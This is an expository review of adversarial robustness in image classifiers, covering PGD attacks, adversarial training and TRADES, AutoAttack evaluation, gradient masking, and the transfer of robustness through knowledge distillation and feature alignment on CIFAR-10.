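# Knowledge distillation and feature alignment for adversarially robust neural networks

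## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and distillation

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Feature alignment applies the same idea inside the network, training the activations at a chosen layer to move towards a target set of activations. Researchers combine these methods because training a robust network from scratch takes a lot of computation, and transferring robustness from another source might take less or produce a more robust network. Most of the experiments concern image classifiers and usually use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship.

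### Finding an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, reproduce the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice. The perturbation budget, written ε, is a conventional limit on the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which most of this literature uses, ε caps the change to each colour value separately. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so no value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

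Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18, a small and widely used convolutional network, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 94.36% of the test images correctly. A strong attack with a budget of 1/255 cut that accuracy to 49.09%, and one with a budget of 2/255 cut it to 4.86%. At 4/255, half the usual budget, accuracy fell to zero.

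Attackers find these changes with the same tool that trains the network. Training computes how the loss (the network's error on an image) responds to each weight, then moves the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and moves the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one jump of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

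$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and α the step size. "Proj" moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, PGD can change a colour value of 100 by at most 8, in steps of 2. It starts from a random value within that range, say 105. If the gradient there is positive, increasing the value raises the loss, so the first step moves it to 107. If the gradient is still positive, the next step gives 109, which is 9 away from the original, and the projection returns it to 108. A neighbouring value with a negative gradient moves down by 2 in the same step. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value with a weak influence on the loss moves as far as one with a strong influence.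 The attack updates all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, typically for 7 to 50 steps.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established PGD as a standard attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. This has held up as a rough guide, though later attacks have lowered many models' accuracy by several percentage points more than PGD does.

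### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard form, as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, training alternates between the two steps. For each batch of images, the program freezes the weights, runs PGD, and then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels. The next attack uses the updated weights, so the adversarial examples always target the current model.

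On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with 7 PGD steps of size 2 and a perturbation budget of 8 produced a network with 87.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on ordinary images when Mądry and colleagues trained it without attacks, so adversarial training lowered this accuracy by about eight points. Similar trade-offs between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images recur throughout the field.

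TRADES, a widely used variant, makes the trade explicit by splitting the loss in two. In the notation of Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, its objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

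The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, on the clean image. The second penalises the difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images. This difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image but 0.6 and 0.4 under attack, the divergence is about 0.23. A larger λ makes predictions steadier under attack but lowers accuracy on clean images.

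The second term of the TRADES loss uses the network's own prediction on the clean input as its target, rather than the correct label. TRADES is therefore already a kind of output matching in which a network acts as its own teacher.

### Measuring robustness

Papers in this field report at least two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because an attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists within the budget. Weaker attacks miss more of these perturbations and so overestimate robustness more.

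Lee and Chung's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of attack matters. All the attacks have the same budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.27% | 52.10% | 42.34% | 40.85% |
| TRADES | 82.70% | 57.14% | 48.81% | 46.46% |

FGSM accuracy alone overstates the robustness of both networks by more than ten points. Even a long PGD run can overstate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network with 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The paper also reports a network trained on plain FGSM examples with a budget of 12/255, which kept 80.23% clean accuracy but had zero accuracy under AutoAttack because it had learned to resist only the one-step attack.

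AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. None of the attacks needs tuning, so evaluators can't make a defence look more robust by tuning them badly. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences and found that the robustness of many had been overestimated by more than ten points.

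AutoAttack slightly overestimates the robustness of standard models. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) tested leading CIFAR-10 models with a combination of 17 attacks. For most of the models listed, this larger set lowered the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The exception was a classifier that mixes several models, which lost almost one point. AutoAttack results for unusual designs therefore deserve more suspicion than those for plain networks.

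Square Attack is in the set to help detect gradient masking, where a defence makes a network's gradients vanish or become uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails to find those examples, and robust accuracy looks high until a different kind of attack is tried. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) describes how a series of early defences failed this way, including defensive distillation, the first attempt to use distillation as a defence. A common warning sign is a gradient-free attack that succeeds where gradient attacks failed. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two PGD versions had missed, as expected for a model without masking. *Auto-ART* cites work showing that TRADES,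 an adversarial training method, can also mask gradients under some settings.

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. This happens late in adversarial training, often just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate. Testing with a stronger attack does not reveal this problem. Lee and Chung measure it as the difference between a network's best robust test accuracy during training and its robust test accuracy at the end. Distilled students can also overfit this way, and how badly depends on the teacher.

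Overfitting also complicates comparisons between papers, because results depend on which training epoch the researchers chose. Plain PGD adversarial training of a ResNet-18 gives 40.85% in Lee and Chung's table. Amini and colleagues got 47.77% with the same type of network, but they kept the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates the result. They used only the two PGD components of AutoAttack, but found that these give almost the same figure as the full set. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the choice of epoch may not explain the whole gap. The seven-point difference between these two versions of the same baseline is larger than the improvements reported for many new methods.

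### The present level

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, in July 2026. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16, a network 94 layers deep and 16 times the standard width, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The average over all 98 entries was 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on the same clean images. The newest robust models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the record has stood for about two years.

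Most of that record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained the network on 500 million samples, nearly all synthetic, and reached 73.71%. They report 267 million parameters for the 70-layer version and 316 million for the 82-layer version, which suggests roughly 365 million for the 94-layer network. Amini and colleagues then added the last point and a half without retraining. Their method replaces internal values close to their channel's average with that average, which leaves an attacker less room to manipulate those values.

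That last step is slightly less certain than the rest. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operation masks gradients. Most of the gain survived Square Attack and an attack designed specifically for the defence, but they ran both checks on a ResNet-18, not the record model.

A perfect score is probably impossible on this benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their network, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named in the label. They estimated human accuracy on the full attacked test set at about 90%. The exact figure is uncertain because it is based on three people, all members of the research team. Still, some of the remaining errors are clearly due to the benchmark.

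### Distillation

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller, not to defend them against attacks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). An ordinary label gives the student model only the class of an image, such as "cat". The trained teacher model's output probabilities, called soft labels, also indicate that the image looks somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a truck.

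A confident teacher hides most of this information, since nearly all the probability sits on one class. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the teacher's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, a temperature of 1 gives 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. A temperature of 4 gives 57%, 27% and 16%, and the ranking of the wrong answers becomes something a student can learn from. The student's loss then combines the true label with the teacher's softened output:

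$$L = (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_S) + a\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{(T)}\,\|\,p_S^{(T)}\big)$$

The subscripts mark teacher and student, the superscript marks probabilities computed at temperature $T$, and $a$ sets the balance between the loss terms. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. On handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 test errors, and its large teacher made 67. Training with the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20 reduced the small network's errors to 74.

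Romero and colleagues carried the idea into the middle of the network in *FitNets* (2015). Their students were deeper than the teacher but much thinner, and hard to train from the output alone. So they chose a middle layer of the teacher as a hint and trained the student's lower half to predict it, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|h_T(x) - r\big(h_S(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

where $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the two layers' activations. The function $r$ is a small add-on, trained along with the student, that converts the student's narrower layer to the teacher's width. It is an early projection head. Ordinary distillation of the whole student followed. On CIFAR-10, a student with about a tenth of the teacher's parameters ended up more accurate than the teacher.

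### Why researchers combined them

Adversarial training is slow. Bartoldson and colleagues measure its computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is a single run of the network on a batch. An ordinary training step takes about three, one to compute the output and the equivalent of two to compute the weight gradients. Ten PGD steps take about 20, TRADES needs one more for the clean prediction that the attack works against, and the final loss and weight update take another six. The total is 27, nine times as many as an ordinary step. Vaishnavi and colleagues measured a factor of about seven with a 7-step attack, and point out that adversarial training must be repeated whenever the architecture changes. Reusing an existing robust network would avoid much of this computation.

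Small networks are also harder to make robust. To resist an ℓ∞ attack, a classifier must correctly classify every permitted image in the box around each training image, which requires a more complex decision boundary than separating the training images alone. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks could not learn such a boundary. After PGD training, these networks predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training made them accurate.

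Networks of practical size do not collapse like this, but they are less robust than the best large models. The best ResNet-18 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reaches about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 25 points below the record. Size accounts for only part of that gap, because the record model also trained on far more data, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a network of 79 million parameters. But phones and cameras need small models, and training them on soft labels from a large robust teacher looks like the natural remedy.

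The two motives lead to different designs. Someone who mainly wants to save computation trains the student on ordinary images and hopes that the teacher's robustness transfers through its outputs or features. Someone who wants the most robust small network keeps the PGD attack in the training loop, accepts the extra computation, and uses the teacher to provide better targets than the labels alone.

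## What it means to align internal features

As an image passes through a network, each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. These numbers are the layer's activations, or features. Nearly all feature alignment methods use a training loss of this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D\big(h_\theta(x_1),\, h^{*}(x_2)\big)\Big]$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, on clean images, attacked images or both. $h_\theta$ is the chosen layer of the network being trained, and $h^{*}$ is the layer that supplies the target. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two versions of the same image, each either clean or attacked. $D$ measures distance, and λ sets the weight of the match relative to the task. Designing a method means choosing the target, the pair of inputs, the layer and the distance.

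### The target and the pair of inputs

The target features can come from a robust teacher, a clean teacher or the network itself. A robust teacher's features stay fairly stable under attack. A clean teacher's features don't, but they usually separate the classes better on ordinary images. In *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Huang and Pan (2020) trained object detectors using a clean teacher, the detector's own clean features, and both together. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained classifiers using only the network itself. This removes the need for a second model, but the target shifts whenever the network's weights change.

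Some targets only make sense with certain pairs of inputs. Giving both networks the clean image takes the least computation because it needs no attack, but it requires a robust teacher, since a teacher trained only on clean images has no robustness to pass on. Matching features of the attacked image to features of the clean image penalises the shift that the attack causes, and it works with any target. Giving both networks the attacked image also requires a robust teacher, because the same perturbation may fool a non-robust one, and the student would then learn to copy the mistake. When the network is its own target, the two inputs have to differ, or the distance between their features is always zero.

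| Method | Target | Input to the trained network | Input for the target | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero and colleagues (FitNets) | Clean teacher | Clean | Clean | Middle |
| Vaishnavi and colleagues | Robust teacher | Clean | Clean | Last before the class scores |
| Xu and colleagues, with teacher | Clean teacher | Attacked | Clean | Last of the backbone |
| Xu and colleagues, without teacher | The network itself | Attacked | Clean | Last of the backbone |
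| Waseda and colleagues | The network itself | Attacked | Clean | Several in the last stage |

FitNets, which was not designed as a defence, is in the table for comparison.

### The distance

Squared error adds up the squared differences between activations, so it responds to changes in both the direction and the length of the feature vector. Cosine similarity, which Xu and colleagues and Waseda and colleagues both use, responds only to direction:

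$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

An alignment loss based on cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vectors, so it can miss a successful attack. Suppose a network computes two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and answers "cat" when the score $h_1+h_2-2$ is positive. A clean image gives features (2, 2) and a score of 2. An attack shrinks the features to (0.5, 0.5), and the score drops to −1. The network no longer answers "cat", but the two vectors point the same way, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1 and the alignment loss is zero. The squared error between them is 4.5. The answer changes because of the constant −2. Without it, the score would fall from 4 to 1 and stay positive. Real networks have such constants in many layers.

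Many methods also simplify the features before comparing them. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each of its channels, and Xu and colleagues average each grid down to a single number because the full set of activations is very large and may be noisy or redundant. But averaging discards position. In a channel with two positions, left and right, activations of (4, 0) and (0, 4) both average to 2, so if an attack moves the response from left to right, the distance between the averages is still zero. A ResNet classifier averages over positions anyway before its final layer, so the loss still compares everything that layer uses. But a detector has to locate the object, and its later layers use the full grid, so the loss can miss changes that affect them.

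A projection head loosens the match in a similar way, because only the head's output has to agree with the target.

### Output matching and robust starting weights

Output matching also trains a network towards a target, but it constrains far fewer numbers. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features before its final layer and only ten class scores after it, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. Output matching ignores these changes, while unpooled squared error penalises them. Penalising them may be wasted effort for a single classifier, but they may matter if the features are later reused for another task. Waseda and colleagues found that, in their own method, aligning features eased the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy more than aligning scores did.

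Another way to reuse a robust network is to copy its weights and continue training from there. This requires the same architecture, at least for the copied layers, and sets only the starting point, so later training can move the weights away from it. An alignment loss acts at every training step and can connect different architectures. Vaishnavi and colleagues, for instance, used an AlexNet to teach a ResNet-50. The two approaches can also be combined, as when Xu and colleagues start the student from the weights of its teacher, a clean detector.

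### The Lipschitz argument

The usual theoretical case for alignment starts from a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

holds for every $x$ and δ. The norm here is usually the Euclidean length. An attack that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of about 1.74, so it can move the output by at most 1.74 times $L$.

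Lipschitz constants multiply from layer to layer, so if one layer can at most triple a change and the next can at most double it, together they can multiply it by at most six. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short general proof. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value. The ReLU function that follows, which sets negative values to zero, never enlarges a change. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) applied the rule to AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. Its upper bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000.

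Xu and colleagues based their detection method on this result. Split the network at the aligned layer $h$, and write $L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ for the constants of the two parts:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \;\le\; L_{\text{after}}\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\| \;\le\; L_{\text{after}}\,L_{\text{before}}\,\|\delta\|$$

Alignment shrinks the gap between the attacked and clean features. A smaller gap lowers the limit on how far the output can move, which in theory makes adversarial examples less likely.

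### Where the argument weakens

Both inequalities are correct, but the product of layer constants is a poor estimate of a real network's sensitivity. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that the product for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest sensitivity they measured at actual images. When they looked for worse cases on a ResNet-18 by blending the most sensitive images, the measured sensitivities less than doubled. Even for a small network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product of 997.54, a tighter bound of 406.72 and a largest measured value of 27.93.

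The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is so large because it is calculated as if every layer received the change in exactly the direction that layer stretches most. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it also does not account for the limited slopes of functions such as ReLU. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite constant over all inputs, so vision transformers have no finite product.

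Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the first claim. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, no perturbation of Euclidean length below $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can change the predicted class. Using AlexNet's product for $L$ and a generous margin of 10, the guaranteed radius is about 0.000009 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing one colour value by a single step of 1/255 is a perturbation over 400 times larger.

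Alignment does not necessarily lower the layer constants either, because a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all possible inputs, whereas the alignment loss only affects features near the training images. The left-hand inequality, with a measured feature gap, is therefore the more useful part of the argument. However, the layers after the aligned one can still amplify the remaining gap. If those layers have a combined constant of 20 and alignment has reduced the feature gap to 0.1, the output can still move by up to 2. Such a move could lower the winning score by 1.41 and raise the runner-up by the same amount, which would erase a lead of 2.8. In AlexNet, the bounds of the three layers after the last convolution multiply to about 50.

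Training can make this amplification worse while the alignment loss improves. In a ReLU network whose own features serve as the alignment target, dividing the aligned features by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten cuts a squared-error alignment loss by a factor of 100. Every output stays the same, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Cosine similarity prevents the loss from falling this way, but it ignores differences in length, as described above. A fixed teacher also prevents it, because the teacher's features set the scale.

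The feature gap that matters is the largest one any permitted perturbation can cause, but training uses only the perturbations its attack finds. Brau and colleagues make the same point about adversarial training in general, which minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss because its inner maximization is approximate. The alignment loss can therefore be near zero under 10-step PGD while the gap is large under a better attack or on test images. A guarantee requires layers with known, small Lipschitz constants, as in the Lipschitz-bounded networks that Brau and colleagues review.

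### Robust and non-robust features

The Lipschitz argument does not cover methods that use only clean images, because their loss never involves an attacked feature. The triangle inequality shows what is missing. Writing $h_S$ for the student's features and $h_T$ for the teacher's,

$$\|h_S(x+\delta)-h_S(x)\| \le \|h_S(x+\delta)-h_T(x+\delta)\| + \|h_T(x+\delta)-h_T(x)\| + \|h_T(x)-h_S(x)\|$$

The last term is small if the student matches the teacher well on clean images, and the middle term is small if the teacher is robust. The training does not control the first term, which is the disagreement between student and teacher on attacked images.

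The argument for expecting it to be small anyway rests on the distinction between robust and non-robust features, which Vaishnavi and colleagues take from Ilyas and colleagues. A feature is any pattern in the image that helps predict the label. It is robust if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse it. Suppose one pattern measures +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another measures +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs. Both classify clean images perfectly, but an attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.05 can flip the sign of the second while barely changing the first. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so the network learns to use both kinds of feature, including non-robust patterns that mean nothing to a person. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust features.

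On this account, a robust teacher's features mostly reflect robust patterns, and a student that reproduces them should rely on the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues supported the idea by training ordinary networks on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. Vaishnavi and colleagues say that their method assumes adversarially trained models learn robust features.

But a student can match the teacher's features on clean images by relying on non-robust patterns. In the example above, it could reproduce the teacher's +1 and −1 exactly by measuring the non-robust pattern and multiplying by 50. An attack that shifts the pattern by 0.05 would then shift the student's feature by 2.5, moving a cat image from +1 to −1.5. Matching hundreds of features at once probably makes such shortcuts harder to learn, but it doesn't rule them out, and the only way to tell whether the finished student has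 learned them is to attack it.

### Collapse and the stop-gradient

When a network is its own target, it can trivially make the alignment loss zero by outputting the same features for every image. An attack then changes nothing, and the Lipschitz constant is zero, but the network can no longer tell a cat from a truck. This failure is called collapse. A fixed teacher prevents it, since constant features cannot match targets that vary from image to image. The classification loss also discourages it, because with ten equally common classes, constant features cannot achieve a cross-entropy below about 2.3, the same as guessing.

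A milder form of feature collapse is harder to notice. The features still differ between classes but move closer together, so the margin shrinks along with the gap between clean and adversarial features. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the size of that gap relative to the margin, so robustness may not have improved.

Waseda and colleagues saw something like this when they applied plain self-alignment to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The cosine similarity between clean and attacked features reached 0.9985, the highest of any method they measured, but a two-dimensional plot showed the classes less clearly separated than with their improved method. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.50%. LBGAT, which trains a network's outputs on attacked images to match a clean network's outputs on clean images, had the lowest similarity, 0.9236, but reached 48.85%. Across these methods, features that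 changed less under attack were not associated with higher robustness. This is evidence against the Lipschitz argument, and although the test is direct, it is rough because it uses only cosine similarity at one layer.

The usual remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the clean features as a constant target during training. The loss then pushes the attacked features towards the clean ones but never directly pushes the clean ones towards the attacked ones. Suppose a feature is 2 on the clean image and 0.5 under attack. Plain squared error pulls both values equally towards 1.25. With the stop-gradient, it pulls only the attacked value, towards 2. An update may still move the clean value, because the same weights produce both.

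Xu and colleagues and Waseda and colleagues both borrowed the stop-gradient from SimSiam, a method by Chen and He for learning features without labels. Collapse is a much greater danger in SimSiam because there is no classification loss to counter it. The stop-gradient changes the path that training takes, but the trivial solution remains, since constant features still give a loss of zero.

In adversarial training, Waseda and colleagues justify pulling only the attacked features toward the clean ones as a way to reduce what they call gradient conflict. With plain alignment, which pulls both sets of features toward each other, the classification loss and the alignment loss pushed more than 40% of the network's parameters in opposite directions. The conflict became strong when they trained with only the pull on the clean features, and eased with only the pull on the attacked features.

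Easing the conflict with the stop-gradient alone lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.93% to 82.47% and its robust accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%. When clean and attacked images already had separate batch normalization layers, which rescale activations using averages over a batch, adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy from 84.35% to 85.51% and robust accuracy from 47.96% to 49.30%. The proposed explanation is that the stop-gradient also weakens the alignment, which lets clean and attacked features drift further apart when they share normalization.

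### Which layer to align

A late layer is preferable under the Lipschitz argument because fewer layers remain after it to amplify the gap. However, aligning a late layer is closest to output matching and gives the earlier layers the least direct guidance. A natural way to choose the layer is to find where in the network an attack disrupts the features.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, measured how an attack affects the features at each layer of a ResNet-152 (a much deeper relative of the ResNet-18) that had no adversarial training. They attached a linear probe to each layer, a single trained layer that predicts the class from the features there, and then attacked the network's final output with a budget of 8/255. The probes' accuracy fell only slightly at most layers but dropped sharply at the very last ones. The attacker's target class also gained probability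 only in those last layers. For example, an image of a dog that the network now labelled a car still had dog-like features in the middle layers.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, had argued for the same pattern on theoretical grounds. They reasoned that an attack seeks the smallest change that fools the final layer, so the altered input may still lie in the region where a classifier attached to an earlier layer answers correctly. This shows that classifiers attached to middle layers can still be right after an attack, but it doesn't establish how often they are.

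High probe accuracy in the middle layers does not establish that they are robust, because it measures only whether the class is still readable. The features may still have moved, and later layers could amplify even a small shift. The attacks also were not aimed at the middle-layer probes. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked one directly, its accuracy fell to zero, while early and late layers were much less affected.

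They nevertheless built a defence on the pattern. It combines the predictions of many layers and feeds the network several noisy, low-resolution copies of each image. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ensemble of three such models, without adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained a single model with the released code and measured 61.8% under AutoAttack. They then attacked a version that averaged the layers' predictions, and used the resulting images against the real defence. They also averaged gradients over the random noise and ran longer attacks. Together, these changes cut robust accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

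The defence had masked its gradients. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, but a drop of 50 points is far larger than the margin of error. They did not repeat the probe measurements, so the finding about where ordinary attacks act still stands. But that finding does not lead to a working defence, because an attacker who knows that the middle layers matter will attack them too.

Few studies directly compare the effects of aligning different layers. Szegedy and colleagues noted early on that perturbing the higher layers' outputs during training seemed more useful than perturbing the input or the lower layers, but they had tested this only on small networks for handwritten digits. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) proposes measuring which layers are most vulnerable and regularising those.

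Waseda and colleagues ran the most useful test, training their full method with different sets of aligned layers on CIFAR-10:

| Aligned layers | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the class scores | 86.28% | 51.78% | 88.87% | 52.50% |
| Last two stages | 87.35% | 52.27% | 88.95% | 50.74% |
| Every block in the last stage | 87.16% | 52.27% | 89.50% | 51.76% |
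| Every ReLU output in the last stage | 87.93% | 52.13% | 90.81% | 52.72% |

Aligning every ReLU output in the last stage gave the best clean accuracy on both networks, up to two points higher than aligning a single layer. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD hardly changed on the ResNet-18, but on the larger network it fell by almost two points when the alignment was extended to an earlier stage. None of the variants aligned early layers alone, and Waseda and colleagues say it remains unclear which layers to align in a new architecture.

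## Copying a robust teacher's outputs and gradients

Most methods for transferring robustness train the student to copy the teacher's class probabilities or how the teacher's output responds to changes in each pixel, without matching internal features. Feature alignment is more complex, so it is only worth using if it does better than these methods.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation used a non-robust teacher. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a teacher on ordinary images at a high softmax temperature. They then trained a second network of the same architecture on the teacher's soft labels at the same temperature, and reset the temperature to 1 when using the network. An attack that alters a few pixels to produce a chosen wrong answer succeeded 95.89% of the time against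 an undistilled classifier of handwritten digits and 0.45% of the time against the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, distillation cut the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks were failing. During training, the network divides its scores by the temperature $T$, so it learns scores about $T$ times larger. The absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network, and to 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. Setting the temperature back to 1 passes these larger scores to the softmax undivided. At a temperature of 100, scores of 5, 2 and 0 become 500, 200 and 0, and the runner-up's probability drops from 4.7% to about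 $10^{-130}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds both that probability and the gradient to zero, which is a case of gradient masking.

Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the scores by $T$ before the softmax. With this and two smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, so the defence added no security. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used attacks that skip the softmax and work on the difference between two scores. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the gradient of that difference 100 times larger but does not change its direction, so a high temperature does not remove it. These attacks succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

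### Distilling a robust teacher on clean images

The next step was to use a robust teacher. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) distilled several adversarially trained teachers into MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, using only clean CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was measured with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Teacher | Teacher, PGD | Student, clean | Student, PGD |
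|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD adversarial training | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD adversarial training | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 56.61% | 85.60% | 21.69% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student, so the student's robustness depends heavily on the choice of teacher. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

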